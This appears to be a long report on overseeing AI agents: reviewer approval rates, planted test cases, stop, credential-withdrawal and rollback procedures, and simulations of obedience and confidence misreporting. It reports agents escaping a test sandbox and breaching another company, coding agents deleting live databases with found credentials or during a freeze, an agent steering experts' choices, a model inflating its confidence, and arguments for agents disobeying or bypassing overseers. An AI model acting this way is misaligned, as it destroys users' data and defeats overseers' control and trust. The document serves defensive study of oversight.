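Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands. The approval rate alone cannot show whether reviewers catch harmful actions, because if 97 per cent of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer and someone who refuses 3 per cent at random will both approve 97 per cent.

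By contrast, users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan comes before the work, describes it in ordinary language and concerns things the user has opinions about, such as which approach to take. The difference suggests that people engage more with a few meaningful decisions than with many small ones. But users often reject a plan because they want a different one, and a user who argues about the approach may still miss a harmful step. Nobody has published how often reviewers catch harmful steps planted in plans.

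Larger choices bring a different problem, because the agent can influence the person who is supposed to judge its work. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the analysts had to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farms and make four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity. Each decision had two reasonable options, and the researchers secretly told the agent to favour one, chosen at random. The agent had to argue for it without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence went against it.

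The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, when about 50 per cent would have meant no influence. Those who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's arguments switched in 60 per cent of cases when it argued for the other option, and in 6 per cent when it agreed with them. Afterwards, 77 per cent reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15 per cent credited the AI. About half of those who answered a final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's.

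The trial does not measure a catch rate, because both options were reasonable and following the agent was not a mistake. The agent had less influence on the final recommendation, which depended more on the numbers. When the agent favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54 per cent recommended doing so, compared with 36 per cent when it did not. Serious errors were also less common among people who worked with the agent (three of 50) than among those who chose to work without one (six of 11), though the second group had less experience. Still, a manager who counts an expert's sign-off as an independent opinion should ask whether the expert formed that opinion before seeing the agent's.

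### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At a severity of 7 out of 10 or more, 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. Deleting rows from a live database falls in this severity range. Manual approval had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

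Unlike the experiment, this evidence comes from real projects, but users chose their own mode. An engineer might keep manual approval for work on live systems because mistakes there are serious. Manual sessions would then contain more severe harm even if the reviews prevented some of it. Assigning the mode at random would avoid this problem.

Anthropic's percentages are also hard to compare because they are shares of flagged sessions only. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all the harmful ones. If they flagged 159 manual sessions in total and 417 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so the comparison can only supplement the experiment.

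### What experienced users do

People change how they oversee an agent as they get used to it. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises the results. New users of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40 per cent. Meanwhile the share of turns in which the user interrupted the agent rose from about 5 to about 9 per cent. (A turn is a stretch of work that the agent does after a message from the user.)

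Experienced users may be directing their attention better. A beginner who approves each step has little reason to interrupt, while an expert lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic favours this interpretation. Another interpretation is that experienced users have stopped looking at most of what the agent does, and their extra interruptions are too few to make up for it.

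The interruptions fit either account. In about a third of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. Users also interrupted because the agent was slow or doing too much, or because they already had enough help. If the same proportion held among experienced users, they would have corrected the agent in about 3 per cent of turns, but nobody knows how many turns needed correcting.

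The rise in automatic approval is ambiguous too. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some users may simply have got round to changing a setting they never liked. People who trusted the agent less may also have left before reaching 750 sessions.

Users' settings give the second reading some support. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allowed any command, and that another 43 per cent had rules with nearly the same effect, such as permission to run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users who were directing their attention well would presumably write narrower rules. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also warns against treating repeated approval as growing trust, because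 it may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. One practitioner refused several requests, saw the agent continue by another route and could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

If experienced users aim their attention better, they should catch a larger share of planted harmful actions than beginners do, even though they review fewer actions. If they have stopped paying attention, they should catch a smaller share. Anthropic's experiment could have tested which is true by comparing testers with different amounts of experience, but the article doesn't report such a comparison.

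### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it needs?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem gets worse with time because overseeing an agent weakens the abilities it requires. They start from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation about the ironies of automation. As a machine takes over more of a task, its operator practises less and follows events less closely. The operator is then least prepared for the rare emergency that the machine can't handle, which is the reason for having an operator there.

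Mitchell and colleagues think that agents repeat this pattern. A developer who no longer writes code loses practice in spotting bad code, and a beginner may never learn to spot it. They cite research linking heavy use of automation and AI to weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and lost skills, including an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also cite developers who say they feel distant from code they must review. The agents could get worse too. If companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents whose work is easy to approve.

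The strongest reply is that these effects are modest and that people will adapt, just as they learned when to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions as part of a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust.

That answer explains why adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show that people fail to adapt. The evidence comes mostly from other kinds of automation, tasks such as essay writing, and people's accounts of their own experience. None of it measures what people catch over months of overseeing agents. Anthropic's testers did badly within a single session, which could happen without any loss of skill. A mathematical model can show what follows if skill decays, but someone still has to measure how fast it decays. An organisation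 could measure this by giving the same reviewers planted cases, and some of the underlying work to do without an agent, when they start and again six months later.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest some remedies that are worth having even if skills don't decay, including regular practice without the agent, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and reviewers who gain nothing from an approval. They also suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's. This may help only a little, since many of the analysts in the trial who had already stated a view changed it once the agent argued against them.

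### Planting harmless cases

A company can measure its own reviewers much as Anthropic did. Mitchell and colleagues call a planted case a "canary". The test could work as follows for a team that approves an agent's payments.

Someone outside the team first collects cases, preferably from the company's own incidents and near misses. The cases should range from obvious to difficult, and might include a payment request whose account number differs from the one on file and a duplicate invoice with a new reference. Two people who know the work should independently agree that each case ought to be refused, because a reviewer who approves a case that experts disagree about has not clearly failed. When Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately about 125 coding actions.

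The planted request then appears in the normal queue, with the same layout and evidence as a real one. Approving it must not trigger a payment, and the organiser should test this first with a request that everyone knows is fake. She should also be on call in case a reviewer correctly telephones the supplier or the security team.

The organiser should plant test cases at random times and record how many requests the reviewer had already handled that day, to check whether reviewers catch a smaller share of them after handling many requests. Planted cases should also be rare, perhaps one in every 100 requests. If one request in five is bad, reviewers will notice and read more carefully than usual, and the measured catch rate will be too high.

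The team also needs to know how many good requests it refuses, because a team that refused everything would have a perfect catch rate. Somebody can estimate this by rechecking a sample of the real requests that were refused. The organiser can also run the planted cases through any automated check and draw up the same two-by-two table as for Anthropic's study. The table will show whether the company's reviewers catch what its check misses, which is more useful to know than either catch rate alone.

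### How many cases are enough

A company learns very little from a handful of planted cases. If reviewers catch five out of ten, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 76 per cent. The table gives 95 per cent intervals for larger tests.

| Planted cases | If reviewers catch 14% | If they catch 50% | If they catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7–26% | 37–63% | 67–89% |
| 100 | 9–22% | 40–60% | 71–87% |
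| 200 | 10–19% | 43–57% | 74–85% |
| 400 | 11–18% | 45–55% | 76–84% |

About 100 cases are enough for most purposes, since they let the organiser tell a poor team from a middling one and a middling one from a good one. If one request in 100 is planted, five reviewers who each handle 80 requests a day would together see 100 planted cases in five weeks. The intervals assume that the cases are independent, so the organiser should spread them across reviewers and kinds of request. If one inattentive reviewer handled all 100, the organiser would learn little about her colleagues.

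Some questions need more planted cases. In one example of the decision rule for choosing which payments wait for a person, the break-even catch rate was about 11 per cent. Twenty planted cases are enough to show that a team catching half of them is above that rate, but 200 might not be enough for a team catching 14 per cent. To have a good chance of detecting a decline as large as the one in Anthropic's study, from 17 to 5 per cent, the organiser would need about 100 cases early in the day and another 100 late in the day. Measuring separate catch rates for easy and difficult cases also requires a full sample of each.

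Small tests can make reviewers look better or worse than they are. Anthropic's 17 per cent miss rate rests on 52 real cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. A team that catches all 30 planted cases in a test could still be missing nearly one harmful request in ten.

Between tests, the company can watch the easier-to-collect signals that Mitchell and colleagues describe. Reviewers may be paying less attention if their reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, if reviews take no longer when the requests become more complex, or if reviewers stop opening the supporting evidence when the stakes are high. None of these signals measures how many harmful actions reviewers catch, and reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a request open while they do something else.

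Planted cases are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Reviewers should know that tests take place, though not when, and should learn the answer soon after each one. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed cases should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. If managers use missed cases to rank or punish people, reviewers will protect themselves by refusing anything unusual, which will delay invoices. A low score across the whole team suggests a problem with the gate itself, and the responsible owner should send it fewer and clearer requests or move the decision to an automated check.

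## Stopping an agent and undoing its work

A company can use planted cases to estimate how many harmful actions its reviewers miss, but it also needs a way to stop the agent and repair the damage when one gets through. This takes six steps: detect the problem, pause new actions, withdraw the agent's credentials, deal with half-finished work and helper agents, restore the earlier state, and decide whether the agent may start again. Each step relies on preparations that the company has to make before the damage begins.

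### Detecting the problem and pausing the agent

An alert has to reach someone with the authority to act on it, and that person needs a rule for what to do when in doubt. In the summer of 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI began stopping the tests 22 days later, on 19 July, after another alert.

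OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a new rule for the most severe alerts. OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June staff needed a reason to stop. Under the new rule, they would have struggled to justify continuing because the alert was genuine, though it might not have counted as severe enough for the rule to apply. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the company is building tools to halt tests by type of agent or task, and to end them automatically if nobody answers the alert.

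The pause also has to work without the agent's cooperation. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out. According to Fortune (2025), the deletion happened during a declared freeze on all changes, but software did not enforce the freeze. When a freeze is only an instruction, the model interprets it like any other text and the agent can still call its tools, so software between the agent and its tools has to refuse every new call.

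Even a real stop button may halt the agent but not the programs it has started. In *1.7.11*, a bug report from October 2025 on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user describes stopping an agent and seeing "Cancelled" while the agent's script kept running. CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026) reports a worse case from October 2026. A helper agent in Claude Code was clearing temporary files when a faulty command began deleting the user's own files, which continued for about 50 minutes. The user tried to stop it and got a message that the task had stopped, but the deletion went on. Whoever stops an agent should therefore check the affected system itself to see whether files are still disappearing.

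### Withdrawing credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system that a request comes from someone with permission. Withdrawing it can block the access of a program that is still running after someone has pressed the stop button, provided the company knows which credentials the agent can use.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, met a mismatched credential during routine work in a test environment and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the database. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. He had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that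 it could delete databases. Withdrawing the credentials PocketOS had meant the agent to use would not have prevented the deletion, because the token was not one of them.

The hosting company, Railway, gave its version of events through an employee, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the account. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab says tokens limited to one project or environment existed, but concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Railway now offers a connection for AI tools that uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's disk.

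In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point says every agent needs its own account, the fewest permissions its work allows and its own live audit trail. A company can then cut off one agent without locking out colleagues or other software. Responders should also search for credentials the agent has found or created. Axios reports that a second model at OpenAI gained new administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

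Excessive permissions also played a part in a disruption at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025, although accounts of it conflict. According to a Financial Times report relayed by The Decoder, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate an environment. A 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon blames a user's misconfigured access controls, which left a role too broad, rather than AI. It says the event affected one cost-tracking service in one region. The company has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

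### Half-finished work and helper agents

Stopping an agent between two steps that belong together can cause harm. If an invoice agent stops after paying a supplier but before marking the invoice as paid, the invoice stays open and somebody may pay it again. An agent changing a traveller's flight might stop after cancelling the old booking but before making the new one. In both cases, stopping a few seconds later would have avoided the harm.

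Databases avoid half-finished changes by grouping related changes into a transaction, which either takes effect as a whole or not at all. A payment needs other protection, such as a unique reference number that lets the bank reject a duplicate. Where an agent works across several systems, its software should log each step before starting it and again after finishing it, so that staff can find any step that was started but not recorded as finished.

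A company needs two kinds of stop. A pause at the next safe point is suitable when someone only suspects a problem. An immediate stop is suitable when the current step is doing the damage, such as a mass deletion, but it can be destructive if it hits the wrong programs. Anthropic describes a near miss of this kind among its own staff's agents. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended AI training jobs on hundreds of processors. Anthropic's automated check flagged the commands before they ran, so detection and the pause both worked and nothing had to be restored. Anthropic chose to publish this success, so it doesn't show how often the check misses such commands.

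Helper agents can go on working after the main agent stops. The software needs to record which agent started which, so that one command can stop them all. That command only works within one organisation. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can act alone on the agents it governs, but not on the other organisations' agents they deal with. It can withdraw its own agent's access to a shared marketplace, but only a supplier can stop the supplier's agent. Contracts should name someone at each company who will answer an urgent request to stop an agent.

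### What people can restore, compensate for or never undo

People can restore a deleted file or an altered setting from a backup. They can only compensate for a payment or a message, by asking for the money back or sending a correction. Neither remedy works for some effects, such as the publication of a secret.

The deletion at PocketOS had consequences of all three kinds. Crane first restored the database from a three-month-old backup, because Railway had kept the newer ones in the same volume as the data. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. It later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups appear unavailable. In the meantime, the old copy did not match other companies' records. For example, the payment company Stripe was still billing some newer customers who had no account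 at PocketOS. Crane spent a day helping rental firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Restoring the data could not help people who had already come to collect a car and found that the firm had no record of them.

Restoring lost work requires a recent backup that the agent cannot reach and staff who have practised using it. In the autumn of 2026, a Swedish television company lost the finished edit of a season weeks before its premiere. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that AI's role is disputed. The broadcaster blamed human factors and a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so editors can recut the season, but it will not air until 2027.

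Staff also have to check the contents of what they restore. In the case that CNews reports, Claude Code found the user's main folders and concluded that nothing was wrong, but the files in them were gone. Counting the files would have revealed the loss.

A stop button helps least with actions that can't be undone, because the harm is done as soon as the agent acts. Anthropic gives another example from its internal use of Claude. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do. If the report had gone online, someone could have deleted the page and stopped the agent from leaking anything else, but could not have deleted copies that strangers had already made. Actions that can't be undone therefore need approval or a delay before they take effect.

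### Deciding who may restart

Restarting agents before understanding why they failed can bring the failure back. In early July 2026, the agents at OpenAI overloaded a shared software service and caused an outage. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed before OpenAI understood the cause. In late May, another team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people leading the July response did not grasp what this meant. Agents regained internet access less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, and the intrusion into Hugging Face followed.

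The responsible owner should decide when to restart, not the team whose deadline is slipping. The company can write rules in advance that allow a restart only after someone has explained the cause and staff have replaced the credentials and checked the restored data. The rules can also require the first new run to be small. OpenAI now says it is setting clearer rules for who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the incident, it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller ones.

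### Ten minutes and 300 changes

Suppose an agent makes 30 changes a minute to customer records, and at noon the changes start going wrong. An alert reaches the on-call engineer at 12:04, after 120 changes. She needs six minutes to open the log, understand it and pause the agent. By 12:10 the agent has made 300 wrong changes.

A rate limit reduces the number of changes an agent makes per minute. A delay before commitment holds each change for a set time before it takes effect. If an agent makes r changes a minute, each delayed by D minutes, and is stopped after T minutes, r × (T − D) changes will have taken effect, or none if D is at least T. This assumes that stopping the agent also freezes the changes still waiting.

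| Arrangement | Changes requested by the stop | Changes in effect |
|---|---|---|
| No limit or delay | 300 | 300 |
| Automatic pause at the alert | 120 | 120 |
| Limit of 5 changes a minute | 50 | 50 |
| Delay of 8 minutes | 300 | 60 |
| Limit of 5 a minute and delay of 8 minutes | 50 | 10 |
| Delay of 15 minutes | 300 | 0 |

The rate limit may help less than this if the alert depends on the number of errors. If the system raises the alert at the 120th wrong change, an agent limited to five changes a minute takes 24 minutes to trigger it. Six minutes later, the agent has made 150 changes, which is half of 300 rather than a sixth.

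A limit on the number of actions also can't prevent a single large one, such as the deletion that the agent at PocketOS carried out with one command. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have left him almost two days to cancel the deletion. Railway's website already had such a delay, but commands sent directly by software skipped it. Railway has since extended the delay to these commands. Abdelwahab shows a simplified version of the program, which schedules a deletion for later by default.

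A long delay suits deletions because people rarely need them to happen at once. A delay is more awkward when a customer is waiting for a refund, or when the agent needs the result of one change before making the next.

Some agents act too fast for an engineer to stop them. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* mentions an earlier incident in which Claude Code deleted nearly 50,000 files in 103 seconds. An alert after four minutes would have come too late. Even an agent making only 30 changes a minute would make another 900 if responders took OpenAI's full 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Where a pause causes little disruption, it makes more sense to pause the agent first and investigate afterwards.

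Companies can also limit how far each change spreads. After several outages of Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, an internal note proposed "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved such tools, and that its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have. Releasing a change to one per cent of customers first would limit how many people such an error affects, whether an agent or an engineer made it.

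### Who holds the power to stop

Many people in an organisation should be able to pause an agent without asking permission, because the first person to notice a problem is often not the agent's manager. It might be the engineer on night duty, a reviewer or a customer service colleague who sees the same odd complaint five times. Only the responsible owner can restart the agent.

People will pause an agent too late if false alarms count against them. Suppose that a pause costs €1,000 in lost work and prevents €50,000 of damage if the problem is real. The pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real problem is above 2 per cent. A company that follows this rule must accept that most of its pauses will be unnecessary, including as many as 49 in 50 of those made near the threshold. An employee who expects a reprimand for each unnecessary pause will wait until she is nearly sure, and by then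 the agent may have finished.

Large stops put more pressure on whoever calls them. OpenAI paused some aspects of its AI training for two weeks after the July incident, and acknowledges significant costs and delays (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In *The fix isn't hard*, an opinion piece in DT Next, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff repeats an allegation that the company pressed employees to limit an investigation into a different incident. OpenAI disputes this. Whether or not the allegation is true, a rule against penalties has to bind senior managers too, because they answer for missed deadlines.

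### Drills and override records

A company can test whether its stop control works by holding drills. The organiser runs an agent on a copy of a live system and has it start making changes that are plainly wrong. As with planted cases, the on-call staff know that drills happen but not when. The organiser records when the alert arrived, when someone pressed stop and, from the affected system's own log, when the last change occurred. She also counts the helper agents still running and measures how long it takes to restore the data and check its contents.

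At least one drill should be held at night, and one when the usual expert is away. Drills on a copy of the agent do not test the live credentials, so somebody should also withdraw a real agent's access at a quiet hour and confirm that its requests fail. A few successful drills are only weak evidence that a stop mechanism is reliable, since one that fails a quarter of the time still has about a 6 per cent chance of passing ten drills in a row.

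Override records show how people act outside planned tests. Each entry should include who stopped the agent and why, how long it took from the first sign of trouble to the last harmful change, what staff could restore, and who allowed the restart. A quarter without any stops might mean that the agent behaved well, nobody was watching, or nobody dared to stop it. To tell these apart, the company also has to record decisions not to stop, such as the one at OpenAI on 27 June. If a team dismissed 38 of 40 alerts and a later audit finds that six of the 38 were real, its staff are waiting too long. The responsible owner should then check how the last person who stopped an agent unnecessarily was treated, since bad treatment could make others hesitate.

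## What simulations show when one short-sighted person directs an agent

A person who can stop or redirect an agent can also use that power against a good plan. She may do so because she is short-sighted, or myopic, meaning that she gives later consequences too little weight by her own or her organisation's longer-term standard. Simulations are useful because the researcher programs the person's preferences and so knows how much worse off each override leaves her, which is very hard to establish in a real workplace. But simulated people are much simpler than real ones, and two of the most relevant simulations do not include a short-sighted person.

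### Three kinds of myopia

A person can be short-sighted because she discounts later outcomes, fails to foresee them, or attends only to what is vivid.

Someone who discounts the future gives later events less weight, even when she knows what will happen. A steady discounter reduces that weight by the same proportion for each further month of delay. A person with present bias gives less weight to everything that is not immediate, so she can change her mind as events come closer. *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (2024) gives an example of someone partway through a plan whose three remaining steps take 2 units of effort each. The alternative takes 1 unit now and 6 later, so the plan takes less effort in total, at 6 units against 7. But she counts later effort at a third of its real amount. To her, the plan seems to take 2 + 4/3 units, or about 3.3, and the alternative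 1 + 6/3, or 3. She switches to the alternative, which takes more effort, although she has learned nothing new.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes simulated agents that look for rewards on a small grid. The myopic agent sees only nearby rewards and goes straight to them, without realising that it could have reached a larger reward further away.

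People think an event is more likely if they can easily recall one like it, so vivid memories can distort their judgement. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. It is harder to simulate, and the simulation in the same paper instead uses an agent that overrates the chance of whatever is most likely to happen next, without modelling memory.

### One override over two months

Suppose an invoice agent proposes to spend part of this month merging duplicate supplier records, which slows payments now but prevents errors later. The plan is worth €2,000 to the company this month and €10,000 next month. The manager can override it and order the agent to clear the backlog instead, which is worth €6,000 this month and €3,000 next month. The override therefore costs the company €3,000 over the two months. (All the figures are invented.)

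| Why the manager overrides | Plan, as she values it | Override, as she values it | What would change her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| She counts next month at half its value | €7,000 | €7,500 | Deciding a month earlier, or getting credit now for later gains |
| She expects €5,000 next month either way | €7,000 | €11,000 | A correct forecast |
| She overrates the risk of losing a supplier | €8,000 | €9,000 | The true frequency of such losses |

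A forecast does not help a manager who discounts, because she already knows the figures. If she has present bias, she would choose the plan if asked a month earlier, because both months would then be in the future and she would halve both totals, to €6,000 for the plan and €4,500 for the override. Asking earlier does not help a steady discounter who halves a benefit for each month of delay, because she would still value the plan at €3,500 and the override at €3,750. The company could persuade either manager by crediting €2,000 of the plan's gain next month to this month's results, which raises its value to her to €8,000. If she discounts only because her bonus depends on this month's figures, the short-sightedness comes from the company's bonus scheme rather than from her.

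A manager who thinks next month will be the same whichever option she chooses needs only the forecast. Deciding earlier would not help her, because she would make the same mistake a month sooner.

In the last case, the plan's value already allows for a 5 per cent chance that late payment drives away a supplier, which would cost €20,000. A supplier left last week, and the manager now puts the chance at 25 per cent, which lowers the plan's value by €4,000. She needs to see how often the company has lost a supplier because of late payment.

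An override does not show which of these reasons led to it, or whether the manager is short-sighted at all. She might value both months equally but think there is an even chance that the clean-up will achieve nothing, leaving next month worth only €3,000. She then expects €8,500 from the plan and €9,000 from the override. If she is right about the odds, overriding is the better decision. The plan is worth following only if the agent's forecast has more than a 57 per cent chance of being right, so a company that took away her override to correct for short-sightedness would lose money whenever the agent's forecasts were less reliable than that.

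### When inferring wishes beats obeying orders

An agent that receives a poor order could try to infer what the person really wants and do that instead. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) identifies when this works better than obeying.

In the simulation, a person orders a robot to take one of ten actions in each round. Each action has ten features, and its value depends on how much the person cares about each feature, which only she knows. She usually orders a good action but sometimes makes a mistake, most often when little is at stake. The probability that she orders an action is proportional to exp(v ÷ β), where v is the action's value to her and β measures how erratic she is. An obedient robot does as she says. An inferring robot estimates what she cares about from all her orders so far, then takes the action that is best by that estimate.

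If the robot has the right model of the person and weighs the evidence correctly, it does at least as well on average in every round as a robot that always obeys. It does better unless she is perfectly rational. Her mistakes are random, so they tend to cancel out as the orders accumulate, and the robot's estimate of her wishes becomes more accurate than any single order. Its advantage is eventually largest when the person is erratic, though it learns more slowly from her because each order is weaker evidence of what she wants. The robot must disobey some orders to gain this advantage, since a robot that always obeys can do no better than its orders.

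A wrong model can reverse the result. When Milli and colleagues left some of the features the person cared about out of the robot's model, the inferring robot could do worse than the obedient one. It also disobeyed more often than it would have with the right model, although it had more reason to defer. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm, and the robot still beat obedience and obeyed more often. Suppose an invoice agent's model covers speed and cost but not a promise the manager made to a supplier. The agent would treat an order to pay that supplier first as a mistake.

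Milli and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether any set of preferences in its model would make each order the best choice. If it often finds none, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when the model was missing features, and just as well when it was not.

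Short-sighted mistakes are harder to deal with because they don't cancel out. If a manager always puts this month first, each order makes the agent more certain that she does not care about next month, and it mistakes her short-sightedness for a preference. The simulation cannot show this because nothing the robot does in one round affects the next. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people do not make mistakes in the way their model assumes.

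An agent that does recognise short-sightedness in its manager would have a reason to bypass her. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a cooperative agent has a reason to leave a decision to a person only if it is unsure what she wants and she is good at choosing. If she chooses badly, it may do better by acting at once or by switching itself off. The agent would have the same reason to bypass its manager if it mistook her justified scepticism about its forecasts for short-sightedness.

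### An agent that misstates its confidence

Milli and colleagues' robot has the same goals as the person. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) instead studied an agent that earns a fee each time the user gives it a task, whether or not it succeeds.

The user can do the task herself, which always works but takes effort, or pay the agent to try. The agent's true chance of success is either 85 or 15 per cent, and delegating is worthwhile only above 60 per cent. The agent knows which it is and reports its confidence as high or low. The user remembers how the agent has performed but considers only the outcome of the current round.

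Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not stable in the two-round game. If the user believed the agent was honest, she would blame any failure on bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without losing her trust.

The researchers then put a language model, gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's place and told it the true chance of success on each task. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the agent's patience, the model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. The researchers also gave it real mathematics questions without telling it its chance of success. Its stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points on average when they simply asked for it, and by 19 points inside the game.

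Arghal and colleagues measured the harm from this behaviour against the gain from trade, which is how much better off the user is with an honest agent than with no agent. A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68 per cent of this gain over two rounds. The loss ranged from 66 to 71 per cent, depending on how much weight the agent gave to its immediate fee. If she knew exactly how often the agent exaggerated, she would still lose about 48 per cent, because she could not tell which high reports were false.

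About two thirds of the trusting user's loss falls in the second round, but the researchers warn that this split is "largely mechanical". They measured only the model's first-round reports and assumed that a dishonest agent would always claim high confidence in the second round, so the split is weak evidence that the damage grows with time.

The 68 per cent does not measure the effect of short-sightedness either. The loss comes from the agent's misreporting, and every user in the study plans for one round only, so there is no far-sighted user for comparison. A far-sighted user might do better by delegating a doubtful task early to test the agent, because users find out how it performs only when they delegate. Someone who considers only the current round will not do this. In a company, records of how often the agent has completed similar tasks would let any user judge how confident to be without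 relying on the agent's own report.

### How delegation can erode skill

As Mitchell and colleagues argued, people who hand work to agents may lose the skill they need to judge it. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, express the process in two equations:

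dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

Here θ (theta) is the person's skill, from 0 to 1, p is the share of tasks she delegates, and a is the AI's skill. In the first equation, her skill improves when she does tasks herself and decays when she delegates them, at a rate set by Δ (delta). The second equation describes how her reliance changes. A worker with skill θ makes an average error of (1 − θ)², so she delegates more whenever the AI's error is smaller than hers. The constant κ (kappa) sets how quickly she adjusts.

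Suppose a person with a skill of 0.4 delegates 30 per cent of her tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5, with Δ = 2 and κ = 3. Her own error is 0.36 and the AI's is 0.25, so in the short term delegating lowers her average error to about 0.33. But her skill grows less than a third as fast as it would without the AI. Because the AI is still better than she is, she delegates more and practises less, and her skill starts to fall before she catches up with the AI. In the end she delegates everything, has no skill left, and her average error stays at 0.25. Without the AI, she would have improved until her error was close to zero.

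If the same person starts by delegating 20 per cent, she overtakes the AI, relies on it less and less, and ends up fully skilled. Small differences at the start can therefore decide the outcome, which is why the paper's title refers to path dependence.

At some point, the person with AI starts to do worse than she would have done without it. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this happens no later than when her unassisted skill would have matched the AI's. A better AI delays it because she would need longer to reach that skill unassisted. The table shows the latest time this can happen, in the model's own units, for a person who starts with a skill of 0.4.

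| AI's skill | Latest crossing | Error if she ends up delegating everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 5.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 10.9 | 0.01 |

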